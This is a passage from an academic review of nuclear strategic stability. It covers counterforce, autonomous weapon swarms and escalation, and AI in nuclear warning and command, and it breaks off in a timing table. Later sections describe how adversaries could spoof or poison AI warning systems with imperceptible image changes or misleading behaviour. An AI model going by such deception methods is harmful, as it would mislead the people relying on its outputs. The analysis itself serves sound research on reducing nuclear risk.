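Ludvik, a political scientist at Charles University in Prague, accepted that the trends Lieber and Press described were real but thought they might have overstated the exposure of submarines and mobile launchers. He was also not sure that vulnerability mattered as much as they implied. Small nuclear powers have always had vulnerable arsenals, and stronger enemies have more than once considered destroying them, but none has done so. Ludvik credited this mainly to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography. He expected accurate conventional weapons to become the greater danger in the long run, because governments that contemplated such attacks in the past preferred not to use nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press had argued the year before that conventional weapons alone would not be enough, since the most powerful American one has the force of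 three to five tons of TNT and the weakest nuclear one about 300 tons.

A more technical dispute, *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, appeared in *International Security* that summer. "Damage limitation" means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. In this exchange of letters, Green, Long and colleagues (2017) debated a 2016 article in which Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter advised the United States to give up trying to limit damage from China's nuclear forces. The Belfer Center's *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons* summarises their argument that China could defeat space-based radar and missile defence with suitable countermeasures and careful operating practices. Both sides cited *The New Era of Counterforce* in support, though the letters were not a direct reply to Lieber and Press.

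Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of ending their analysis at a convenient point, after China's countermeasures but before the American responses. They argued that the United States could tell Chinese decoys from missiles with sensors that register many wavelengths. If China jammed radar satellites, the jamming would show roughly where to look. Launchers in the mountains would have to move slowly along a few steep roads, and crews on long patrols would need fuel, rest and instructions and would eventually use the radio.

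Glaser and Fetter agreed that every countermeasure invites another, and conceded that large constellations of small satellites would make mobile missiles harder to hide. They calculated what an attacker could do with nearly perfect information. In the thirty minutes a missile takes to arrive, a launcher that can cross open ground at 65 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within an area of 3,300 square kilometres. The entire American ballistic missile force, 1,490 warheads under the treaty limits of the time, could cover between 25,000 and 60,000 square kilometres with enough blast to wreck such vehicles, and would therefore destroy 8 to 20 of them.

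Those launchers were hypothetical. Glaser and Fetter placed them in the Gobi Desert, where a vehicle can drive in any direction, and thought China should be able to build them. Green and Long described the existing Chinese launchers as heavy vehicles with limited manoeuvrability that would probably fire only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker would have far less ground to cover against those. But the calculation shows that a rich country with plenty of empty land has a way to protect its missiles, and Glaser and Fetter listed cheaper ways, such as deploying hundreds of jammers for every missile or covering real launchers with materials that make them look like decoys.

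Their last and most worrying countermeasure was for China to launch on warning if hiding failed, using the same kind of small satellites that help an attacker find launchers to detect the attacker's missiles as they take off. China could also predelegate launch authority. Glaser and Fetter thought China might reasonably accept the added risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Green and Long doubted that an authoritarian government would take these steps, since Soviet leaders had abhorred predelegation. If they were right, China would be more exposed to attack, though at less risk of such a launch.

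Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University raised a different objection in the same exchange. He denied that damage limitation must reach some threshold to be worthwhile, because any president would want to save as many lives as possible. On this view, how many people survive matters more than the probability of destroying every launcher. Glaser and Fetter replied that above a certain level of destruction, each reduction in damage brings little benefit, while the effort to achieve it makes war more likely.

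The journal did not publish a direct challenge to Lieber and Press until the winter of 2018–19, when Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018), in *Correspondence*, debated whether the new era was a "new error". The disagreement over feasibility is narrower than the tone of the letters suggests. Lieber and Press had themselves written that countries with considerable resources could keep their forces survivable, though at great cost. Their argument is strongest for North Korea, which has little territory and limited means, and weakest for Russia and for China if it is willing to spend.

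### How much of this was about AI

Very little of this work was about AI. The introduction to the 2017 article mentions AI once, in a list that also includes guidance systems, sensors, data processing and communication. The policy brief names it once, among six technologies that add to the effect of accuracy and sensing. Lieber's abstract for a talk also called *The New Era of Counterforce* doesn't mention it, and neither does Ludvik's review. The silo calculations depend on accuracy, explosive power and reliability, and the North Korean study depends on what sensors can see from where. Long and Green's history is about microphones, intercepted radio messages and drones. They came closest to discussing AI in their 2017 letter, which said that efforts to automate and combine sensor data would help the hunt for mobile missiles.

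AI became more prominent in the argument after 2017. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) listed it last among six trends in sensing, as a way to sift data and identify targets. By 2023, Press thought the growth in computing power, which lets AI pick out hidden and moving targets, was perhaps the most important trend. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, lists machine learning among the technologies that have reopened the debate.

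There was good reason to add AI to the argument. Sensors that watch continuously produce far more images and recordings than analysts can examine, and a program that recognises launchers could find ones that analysts would miss. But because the same program would look for every launcher, its successes and failures would be linked, and one type of camouflage that deceived it might hide them all. That would upset calculations that treat the chance of finding each launcher as independent. In 2017 nobody in this debate had tested such a program or estimated how well it would have to work. Scholars who cite Lieber and Press for the danger from AI are therefore citing evidence about accuracy and sensors and adding their own inference about AI.

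Glaser and Fetter's desert calculation shows one limit to that inference. They assumed that the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was and could retarget its missiles instantly, but the launcher still escaped during the half-hour flight. Better image recognition would not shorten that flight. To hit the launcher, the United States would have to send new coordinates to warheads already in flight, and it had refused to build missiles that accept such messages because it feared an enemy would jam them or send false ones.

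## Autonomous weapons and the speed of escalation, 2017 to 2019

Lieber and Press wrote about attacks on nuclear forces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), published in *Survival* a few months later, described how escalation could begin on the conventional battlefield. It argued that if both sides in a crisis deploy weapons that fire without waiting for human orders, an accident might become a battle within seconds, and the losing side might start to fear for its nuclear forces. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article ends by calling for a ban on such weapons.

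An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Altmann and Sauer wrote that no such weapon was yet operational, but according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. The claims differ because they rely on different definitions. The Phalanx gun on American warships can shoot at incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator switches that mode on. Altmann and Sauer call it "automatic" because it repeats a fixed response in a narrow setting. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that would move through open terrain for long periods and choose among many kinds of target, though they admit the line is blurred.

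### The pressure to delegate

Altmann and Sauer took their idea of stability from a 1985 report on missile defence by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The report made the usual distinction between arms-race and crisis stability. It defined a weapon as destabilising in a crisis if it gave governments a strong reason to start a nuclear attack, and above all "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". The last phrase suited Altmann and Sauer's purpose well because it made haste a danger in itself.

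The two kinds of instability reinforce each other. The Cold War arms race produced missiles that carried several warheads for separate targets, which made a first strike more tempting. Fear of a first strike was one reason countries built missile submarines.

Altmann and Sauer expected an arms race in autonomous weapons because the technology spreads easily. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which anyone can copy or steal. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had grown from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

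They also thought competition would push governments to let machines decide whether to fire. A remotely piloted drone loses time while signals travel to and from its operator and while the operator thinks, so a drone that needs no operator has an advantage. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber attacks. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

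Altmann and Sauer summarise Work as saying that delegation will "inexorably" happen. The words they quote are more tentative, and he also said that the Pentagon had not fully resolved the issue. Even so, Work had described the circumstances in which he might accept delegation despite opposing it, and officials in Moscow or Beijing could reason the same way.

### When two swarms meet

The article centres on an encounter between two swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements with one another. The Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer imagine armed swarms from two rival states operating close together during a severe crisis. In an earlier blog post, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*, they had argued that a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other within a missile's flight time, which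 is only seconds at such short range. Each side would therefore have to program its drones to respond at the first sign of an attack, or risk losing them. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a software fault could then set off a "counter-attack" against an opponent that had not attacked, and the opponent's drones would strike back.

Swarms share the testing problem that Borning saw in nuclear warning systems, because neither government can test its software against the other's. Altmann and Sauer therefore looked for evidence in civilian life. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped bring down share prices in New York within minutes. The fall lasted until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading, but no authority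 could impose such a pause on two hostile states.

The analogy supports the claim that programs can interact in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about how far a clash would spread. Two programs can keep raising a price for as long as they run, but two swarms stop fighting when they run out of drones. The fighting would grow after that only if people ordered more of it or governments had connected other weapons to the same automatic rules.

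Altmann and Sauer's strongest comparison is with the false alarms of the Cold War. Officers such as Petrov had time to check a warning because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, but swarms of autonomous weapons would leave no time to check.

Relatively little of the article concerns nuclear weapons directly. Small drones, with payloads of a few hundred grams, could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes, or kill political leaders. A government that saw that its nuclear command was exposed to such drones would become more nervous, even if its rival had no plan to attack. Altmann and Sauer also thought that swarms would make deliberate surprise attacks more attractive, because swarms are cheap and hard to stop, and put no soldiers at risk. They accepted an anonymous reviewer's point that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used, and did not expect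 runaway escalation where only one side had swarms.

### Five invented crises

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018), published in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, uses five scenarios to examine how autonomous weapons might affect escalation. Leys, a law student at Yale, was less sure that autonomy would always make a crisis worse.

In the first scenario, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians, and Russia blames the automatic targeting system. Nobody can check the claim, which might let the United States treat the attack as an accident and avoid a war with Russia on Turkey's behalf. In the second, a Chinese drone harasses an American fighter over the South China Sea, and one of the fighter's autonomous escorts rams it. Leys thought both governments would find this easier to ignore than a pilot's death. He compared the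 outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. But leaders might send more patrols if they no longer had to risk pilots, so he expected such incidents to become more common but less dangerous.

The third and fourth scenarios concern the willingness to fight. If robots replace American troops on the border between the Koreas, South Korea may doubt that the United States would go to war over lost machines, and might even build its own nuclear weapons. But in a Middle Eastern civil war, stealthy autonomous aircraft would let a president carry out threatened air strikes without risking pilots.

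Only the fifth scenario closely resembles the danger that Altmann and Sauer described. An American drone fires first on a Chinese radar, and the clash destroys the records that might have explained why. In the war that follows, each side attacks the other's communications. The United States has already sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships, and it cannot recall them after a ceasefire. One of them sinks a cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. Autonomy prolongs the war because the United States cannot keep its promise to stop fighting.

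None of the five crises ends in nuclear use, and Leys offered them as illustrations of possible mechanisms, not as predictions. He also argued that engineers could not simply remove the uncertainty, because a more adaptable enemy would easily beat a weapon with perfectly predictable behaviour. Militaries will therefore accept some unpredictability. They will also keep replacing their software, and what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next.

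In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues raised the possibility that a third party could use autonomous weapons to provoke two rivals into fighting each other, which makes the first scenario less comforting. If nobody can tell a malfunction from an attack, governments will also find it harder to tell which country attacked.

### Horowitz on speed and uncertainty

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019) focused on two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, and considered how both would interact with uncertainty. Nobody yet knew what such weapons could do, and a government cannot see how its rival has programmed them, just as Schelling's inspector could not see the rules behind a warning system.

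*Article Review 137*, by the political scientist Ryan Grauer (2020), covers the issue in which the article appeared. According to Grauer, Horowitz thought uncertainty could encourage or discourage arms races. Governments can't easily judge a rival's progress, because much of the research also has civilian uses, and fear of falling behind might start a race. But officers dislike weapons they do not trust, which might discourage one. Horowitz expected little disruption in the short term and left the long term open. He also thought arms control would be difficult, since governments would struggle to write limits for a technology whose abilities they do not yet understand.

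Horowitz found a similar tension in a crisis. Speed gives an advantage to the side that strikes first, but a commander who is unsure how his own weapons will perform, or how the enemy's will respond, has a reason to hold back. Altmann and Sauer treated unpredictability almost entirely as a source of accidents, while Horowitz also saw it as a source of caution.

Both could be right, because the two effects occur at different moments. Caution can restrain a leader who is deciding whether to deploy the weapons or attack with them, but it has no effect once two swarms are close together with permission to fire. Uncertainty might therefore lead to fewer deliberate attacks but more accidental clashes among governments that deploy the weapons anyway.

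Horowitz restates his nuclear argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), citing his earlier article. A government may worry that a conventional war fought at machine speed would defeat it, or kill its leaders, before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might prepare by adopting launch on warning or predelegation, perhaps years before any war. None of this requires AI in the nuclear warning system. In a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz called the potential risk from conventional autonomy "large" and pointed out that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster.

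The 2026 essay also presents the counterargument that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so losing quickly would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This counterargument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, because even a purely conventional war could then threaten nuclear command. Horowitz adds that researchers still lack the evidence to settle the question.

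In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz was more specific about who might be in danger. He told listeners to worry about North Korea rather than the United States, because a country whose nuclear forces can survive any attack can retaliate however fast the enemy moves. He was less worried about autonomous aircraft flying a mission that people have assigned than about a commander who lets an algorithm run a large war and choose which weapons strike which targets, because the algorithm would replace human judgement about the course of the war.

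### From a swarm clash to fear for nuclear command

The following invented crisis combines these arguments into one sequence of events. The setting comes from Leys, the opening from Altmann and Sauer, and the ending from Horowitz and from research on how a conventional war might affect nuclear forces. The times are assumed, except for the general point that swarms could fight within seconds.

| Time | Event | What the step rests on |
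|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over the South China Sea, an American drone's software mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame, and the drone fires on a Chinese swarm. | Analogy with the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and an assumption that both governments let drones fire without approval |
| 2 seconds | The Chinese drones fire back, and both swarms join in. | Analogy with trading programs |
| 30 seconds | Few drones remain on either side. | Assumption |
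| 10 minutes | Commanders learn what happened. No flight records survive, and each government blames the other. | Assumption, from Leys's fifth scenario |
| 1 hour | Fearing that it would lose the next clash just as quickly, the United States strikes Chinese radars and communication centres. | Evidence that governments plan such strikes, and an assumption that one would order them so soon |
| 2 hours | Chinese leaders lose contact with some nuclear units that relied on the same centres. | Indirect evidence that the two kinds of forces share communications |
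| 3 hours | The leaders fear an attack on themselves and their nuclear forces. They predelegate launch authority. | Analogy with the Soviet Perimeter system, and an assumption that China would respond in a similar way |

The evidence for the strikes and the shared communications comes from Acton (2018), who calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". He found that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war. Because some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and conventional brigades, he inferred that some of the brigades' command systems may be in the same places. None of this evidence depends on AI.

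Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?*, printed directly after Lieber and Press's article in *International Security* in 2017, explained why a conventional war with the United States might lead China to use nuclear weapons. Such a war could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and wartime fear could make the threat look even worse. Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that an attack on their nuclear forces had begun. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad choice, despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

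Ellsberg's model shows why limited use is more plausible here than an all-out first strike. With the earlier figures for well-hidden missiles, a loss of 90 from retaliation and 100 from being attacked first, the threshold for striking first is 90 per cent in peacetime. If China's leaders are losing a war and have already lost 50, the threshold drops to (90 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 80 per cent. It falls no further because the American arsenal is intact. Drone warfare does not make American missiles easier to destroy, so the larger danger comes from China's growing fear of attack and from rules that make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

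Machines control only the first 30 seconds of these three hours. The Soviet Union took years to build Perimeter, but in the invented crisis a government rearranges its launch authority in an afternoon. At ten minutes nobody has died, and the leaders can blame a malfunction, the excuse that Leys described.

The later steps follow only if leaders feel they must act quickly because the next fight would also last seconds, or if the drones themselves attack nuclear command, as Altmann and Sauer feared. Such an attack would remove most of the time from the sequence, but it could happen only if governments had already sent armed swarms within reach of each other's command posts.

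If each of the six steps after the first shot has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the crisis reaches the last step about 1.6 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it gets there about 26 per cent of the time. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, which are far enough apart to support either alarm or calm.

### The special issue and Talmadge's reply

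Horowitz's article appeared in a September 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* edited by Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge. The editors disputed the view that new technologies would uniformly make the world more dangerous. In their introduction, which Grauer quotes, they wrote that historically "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict". They concluded that a technology can have multiple effects, which can depend on circumstances and even contradict one another. The issue brought autonomous weapons into an established debate about technology and war, but only Horowitz's article, of the six main ones, was chiefly about AI.

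The other papers make that conclusion more specific. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a formal model to show that growing investment in cyber weapons could favour attackers at first and defenders later, and suggested that the same might happen with drone swarms. Jacquelyn Schneider argued that when a military depends on a centralised network, both sides have a reason to strike first, since the enemy can gain a great deal by destroying the network and the owner wants to act before losing it. If she is right, the strike one hour into the invented crisis is more plausible, but governments could make it less likely by dispersing their networks. Heather Williams, writing about hypersonic missiles, and Tristan Volpe, writing about 3D printing, both thought that governments could limit the dangers by agreement or by accepting monitoring.

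Grauer concluded that the issue had shown the dire predictions were unjustified. The articles do not go that far, because Horowitz left open what would happen in the long term and Schneider described crises in which both sides would have good reason to attack. Grauer's criticisms are more persuasive than his conclusion. The contributors defined strategic stability in different ways, so their findings do not support a single answer. They also mostly examined technologies one at a time, although armies will use them together. The invented crisis needs autonomous drones, long-range conventional weapons and shared communications, and it would probably stop early if any were missing.

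By 2026 the tone had changed. The introduction to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that new technologies are affecting stability so much that the old assumptions about rationality and deterrence no longer hold.

Talmadge's own contribution, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), was the only one to examine escalation after a war has begun. She tested the role of technology in three Cold War cases and largely doubted that new weapons had independently caused escalation that governments would otherwise have avoided. More often, technology strengthened political and strategic pressures.

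One of her cases was MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that threatened massive nuclear retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* explains that NATO made the threat when it had only rudimentary means of carrying it out. As the weapons improved, policymakers became more cautious about using them. If technology had been driving the policy, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

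*The People Behind the Guns* finds the same pattern in South Asia. India launched air strikes inside Pakistan in 2019 without the advanced Rafale fighter, and its prime minister later said the country had felt the lack of it. But the paper questions how far Cold War cases apply to two neighbours with unequal forces and frequent border skirmishes, where even a small technical advantage could make one side fear a first strike.

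Autonomous weapons raise a further difficulty for Talmadge's argument. In MC 48, political leaders chose the threat and then acquired the means to carry it out, whereas the fighting in Altmann and Sauer's clash starts without anyone choosing it. Leaders would still have decided beforehand to deploy the swarms and allow them to fire, and they would decide afterwards how to respond. Talmadge's evidence is relevant to those two decisions, but it cannot show how often the swarms would start shooting in between, because no weapon in her cases could open fire on its own.

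## AI in nuclear warning and command, 2018 to 2021

Altmann and Sauer imagined crises in which software fired the first shots, but people still read the nuclear warnings and decided how to respond. From 2018, other writers asked what would happen if AI also took over some of that work. They argued that AI could make errors more likely and leave leaders less time to catch them.

Much of this argument developed outside the journals. RAND published Geist and Lohn's report in 2018, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green circulated *A Stable Nuclear Future?* as a paper in December 2019. James Johnson cited both in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, which brought the subject to the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2020.

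### The RAND workshops

Geist and Lohn reported on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 for nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials, with 15 to 19 people at each. Participants in the first workshop imagined several futures, such as one in which China matches the American and Russian arsenals and one in which Pakistan stops an Indian invasion with nuclear weapons. They then asked what nuclear-armed states would want from AI. Most thought AI would make a standoff more dangerous, though they also supposed that every destabilising technology would have a counter.

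At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could find and target an enemy's hidden forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing, and the group thought such fakes would always let a state hide its launchers. Officials at the third workshop preferred to attack the enemy's sensors and communications instead of fooling its software, but in a crisis such attacks could themselves cause inadvertent escalation.

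Geist and Lohn sorted these opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks were too hard for AI to change much, even by 2040. "Alarmists" expected it to upset the nuclear balance, and some wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could deceive it. A government that can fool its rival's launcher-hunting software might feel safer, but one that thinks it can fool its rival's warning software might be tempted to attack. Geist and Lohn suspected that their workshops had too few Complacents, since the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most.

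Geist and Lohn looked ahead to 2040 and set aside the possibilities that AI research would stall, which would change little, or produce a superintelligence, which would save or destroy humanity regardless of nuclear strategy. They concentrated on AI that outperforms people at some tasks and fails at others. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 a program might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and mentioned that the company DeepMind was working on StarCraft, a computer game of war and logistics. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's leading players in early 2019, as Johnson notes. But a program can practise StarCraft as often as its designers like, which is impossible with nuclear war.

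### A launcher hunter and a trusted adviser

RAND's first detailed case was the hunt for mobile launchers. Glaser and Fetter had assumed a half-hour missile flight, and Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to estimate the effect of firing from closer. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones could cover the area that one launcher might have reached. Nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could cover it with one or two warheads, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough.

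An attacker would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them. The attacker would then have only minutes to use them, and the defender might fire first for fear of losing its missiles. But governments can count and inspect weapons near a border much more easily than software, so Geist and Lohn suggested agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

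They also argued that the AI could do harm even if it worked poorly, because a rival that believes it works may build more missiles or put them on alert. This makes the argument hard to refute, since a failed system could be as dangerous as a successful one. Observers can still check the prediction that rivals will change their forces out of fear.

The other case was an AI that advises leaders in a crisis but has no connection to the weapons. Some participants could not imagine a president listening to one, but others could, and the difference seemed to follow age. Geist and Lohn feared that people who rely on software for driving directions and routine emails would come to trust it with far harder questions. An enemy might also attack because it believed it had found a pattern of launches that the adviser would classify as harmless.

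The most hopeful proposal was to give the adversary a copy of the program, so that each side would know how the other was likely to read its actions. But a rival could also use the copy to provoke right up to the threshold for retaliation. Participants agreed that the greatest danger would come just after AI acquired a new ability, when people understood its faults least. Geist and Lohn expected AI to eventually make fewer errors than people do.

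### Who would accept risky automation

Horowitz and colleagues also considered the weapons themselves. An uncrewed nuclear bomber could stay in the air much longer than a crewed one, making it harder to destroy on the ground. B-2 crews had flown for at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80. But if the link failed or an enemy broke into the software, nobody on board could regain control. In 2011 a secret American drone came down in Iran, and a nuclear-armed one might be lost in the same way.

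Russia was developing Status-6, also known as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would steer itself to the American coast. At its reported top speed, it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the war might end before it arrived. Horowitz and colleagues thought it would add little to Russia's ability to retaliate because it could not reach inland targets.

They also considered conventional forces. Robots might shadow missile submarines, and an army that expected to lose to a more automated opponent might rely more on nuclear weapons.

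Their main prediction was that the governments most worried about their second-strike capability would be the most willing to accept risky automation. A country that might lose its whole arsenal in a first strike has more to fear from missing a warning than one that can retaliate after any attack. The Soviet Union fits this pattern, since it built Perimeter out of fear of a strike on its leaders. American officers, whose forces were more secure, were wary of automation. In 2016 the general in charge of the US bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop" on nuclear missions.

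Johnson agreed that insecure states would be more inclined to automate, but added that authoritarian governments would be too, because automation lets a leader who fears a coup keep control among a few trusted people. Both explanations apply to China and North Korea, so those cases cannot show which is right. Democracies with small arsenals, such as India, would make a better test. If they automate as readily as authoritarian states with equally vulnerable forces, insecurity explains more than the type of government does.

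### Where the errors would come from

Writers of this period often listed the dangers of AI together, but the dangers have different causes and need different remedies.

One problem with using AI for nuclear warning is the lack of data. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so a warning program has no real examples to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues add that a country preparing a first strike may look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch on warning. Geist and Lohn point out that human officers also lack this experience and that simulations might help, while Johnson thinks relying on simulated attacks would be extremely risky.

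Peacetime experience can prove little about a warning system's reliability. Suppose, for example, that a system should give no more than one false alarm in 10,000 days. Engineers would have to watch it for about 82 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent sure that it meets this standard, and they would still not know how often it would miss a real attack.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose the system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is real about 1 per cent of the time. If the chance during a crisis is one in a thousand, the same alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. An officer therefore could not learn how to read an alarm in a crisis from decades of peacetime service. The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis,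 when both sides move their forces in unfamiliar ways.

Better data would not prevent deception, known as spoofing. By 2019 researchers had shown that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a neural network misidentify it with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that nobody had a solution. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, or behave in misleading ways for years so that a program learned the wrong lesson. Spoofing a nuclear warning system would probably be harder than altering a picture, because the enemy might have to move real forces in a particular pattern without knowing what else the system was monitoring.

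Johnson took deception further and imagined a third party using it to start a war between two countries. In his scenario, a terrorist group posts forged satellite images that show one country's mobile launchers on the move. The rival government cannot verify the images in time and escalates under public pressure. Johnson's closest precedent was a 2017 hoax in which American military families in South Korea received false orders to evacuate. He wrote about the idea again in a 2021 article on "catalytic" nuclear war, the older term for a war that a third party sets off. The forgery deceives people, though, so it would work just as well if no government had put AI into its nuclear command, and banning AI from launch decisions would not stop it.

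Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's error. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their automated systems had misidentified. People made the final decision to fire both times. US Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Johnson concludes that having a human in the loop is not enough, and cites research showing that people make less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do with a colleague. He also notes that training people about the bias reduced some kinds of error.

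Horowitz and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which people trust an algorithm too little. In some experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake went back to human forecasters, even though the algorithm was more accurate. Officers may therefore trust a warning system too much after years without a fault and too little after one false alarm. The design of the display may also matter. Petrov's screen showed the words "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen showing only the flash would make the uncertainty plainer, though the officer would then need time to interpret it.

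The most instructive case is VRYAN, a program that Soviet intelligence built to compare the strength of the two superpowers and warn when the Soviet Union would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' fears. The program turned these reports into figures, which the leaders, many of them engineers, may have found more convincing than a colleague's opinion. The results added to the alarm of 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise. The program contributed to that alarm without being hacked or controlling any weapons, because it made the leaders' own suspicions look like independent evidence.

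Predelegation is a deliberate choice, which a government might make because it fears losing its leaders more than it fears any of these errors. Johnson reported that nuclear-armed states generally agreed that machines should not make launch decisions, but not every strategist accepted this. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible (quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 review of the debate).

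A government might also hope to deter a conventional attack by announcing that its computers would launch nuclear weapons in response. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that it could prove this. They borrowed Herman Kahn's image of two drivers speeding towards each other, in which one wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A state that automates retaliation in secret software also gives up its ability to swerve, but its opponent cannot see that it has done so and therefore has no reason to swerve first.

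Johnson worried more about unintended delegation, in which commanders keep formal authority but the software selects the information and suggests the response until they approve it out of habit. He writes in his abstract that such tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing", but in the article itself he calls them "not necessarily destabilizing" and lists ways they could help, including fewer errors from fatigue and better protection against cyber attacks. The evidence supports only the milder claim. One of his examples, an American program that tried to predict an enemy's moves five hours ahead, came from research on ground combat.

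### Russian and Chinese fears

Most of these writers were American or British. SIPRI tried to widen the discussion with workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo, followed by three volumes. The first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin 2019), collected the views of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. They generally agreed that the main danger was armed forces overlooking the limits of current AI. Several thought AI worsened old risks more than it created new ones, so familiar remedies, such as taking missiles off high alert or promising not to use nuclear weapons first, would still work. The East Asian volume came out later in 2019 and the South Asian one in 2020.

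Russian analysts had been arguing in the military press about how vulnerable their forces were. According to Geist and Lohn, they tended to assume the worst about present and future American technology. Russia had once planned to give up its large silo missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it then developed a new silo missile, the Sarmat, apparently because its leaders no longer trusted the mobile ones to survive. The silos would probably not survive either, so the change suggested that Russia meant to launch during an attack instead of waiting for it to end. This is some of the best evidence that fear of AI can do harm before the AI works, but it is indirect. The same leaders also feared American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so AI was at most one of several reasons for the change.

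Lora Saalman, who edited SIPRI's East Asian volume, found that Chinese officials feared missing a real attack more than they feared a false alarm. American officials worried more about false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues used her work to explain China's investment in AI that might recognise a disarming strike sooner. Johnson repeats the finding but defines a missed warning as mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, which is a different error from missing an attack and has a different remedy. He also states that open sources contained no unambiguous evidence that China was putting AI into its nuclear command or planned to soon.

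If Saalman is right, the two countries could buy identical software and set it differently. They would then face the problem Schelling described in 1958, in which each side's setting affects the other's safety and neither can see the other's.

### Thirty minutes

Whether AI would make leaders hurry depends on how much time they have now. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that only the president can order a US nuclear launch, a rule the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have at most two to three minutes to weigh the options. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten minutes.

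The rest of the half hour is for confirming that the attack is real and launching missiles in response. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes, so the seven minutes presumably include the climb. For the missiles to get clear of the explosions, the president would have to decide by about minute 23.

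According to Johnson, NORAD has less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes American warning rules from 2011, under which radar should confirm what infrared satellites have detected.

| Minute | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles. | Starting point |
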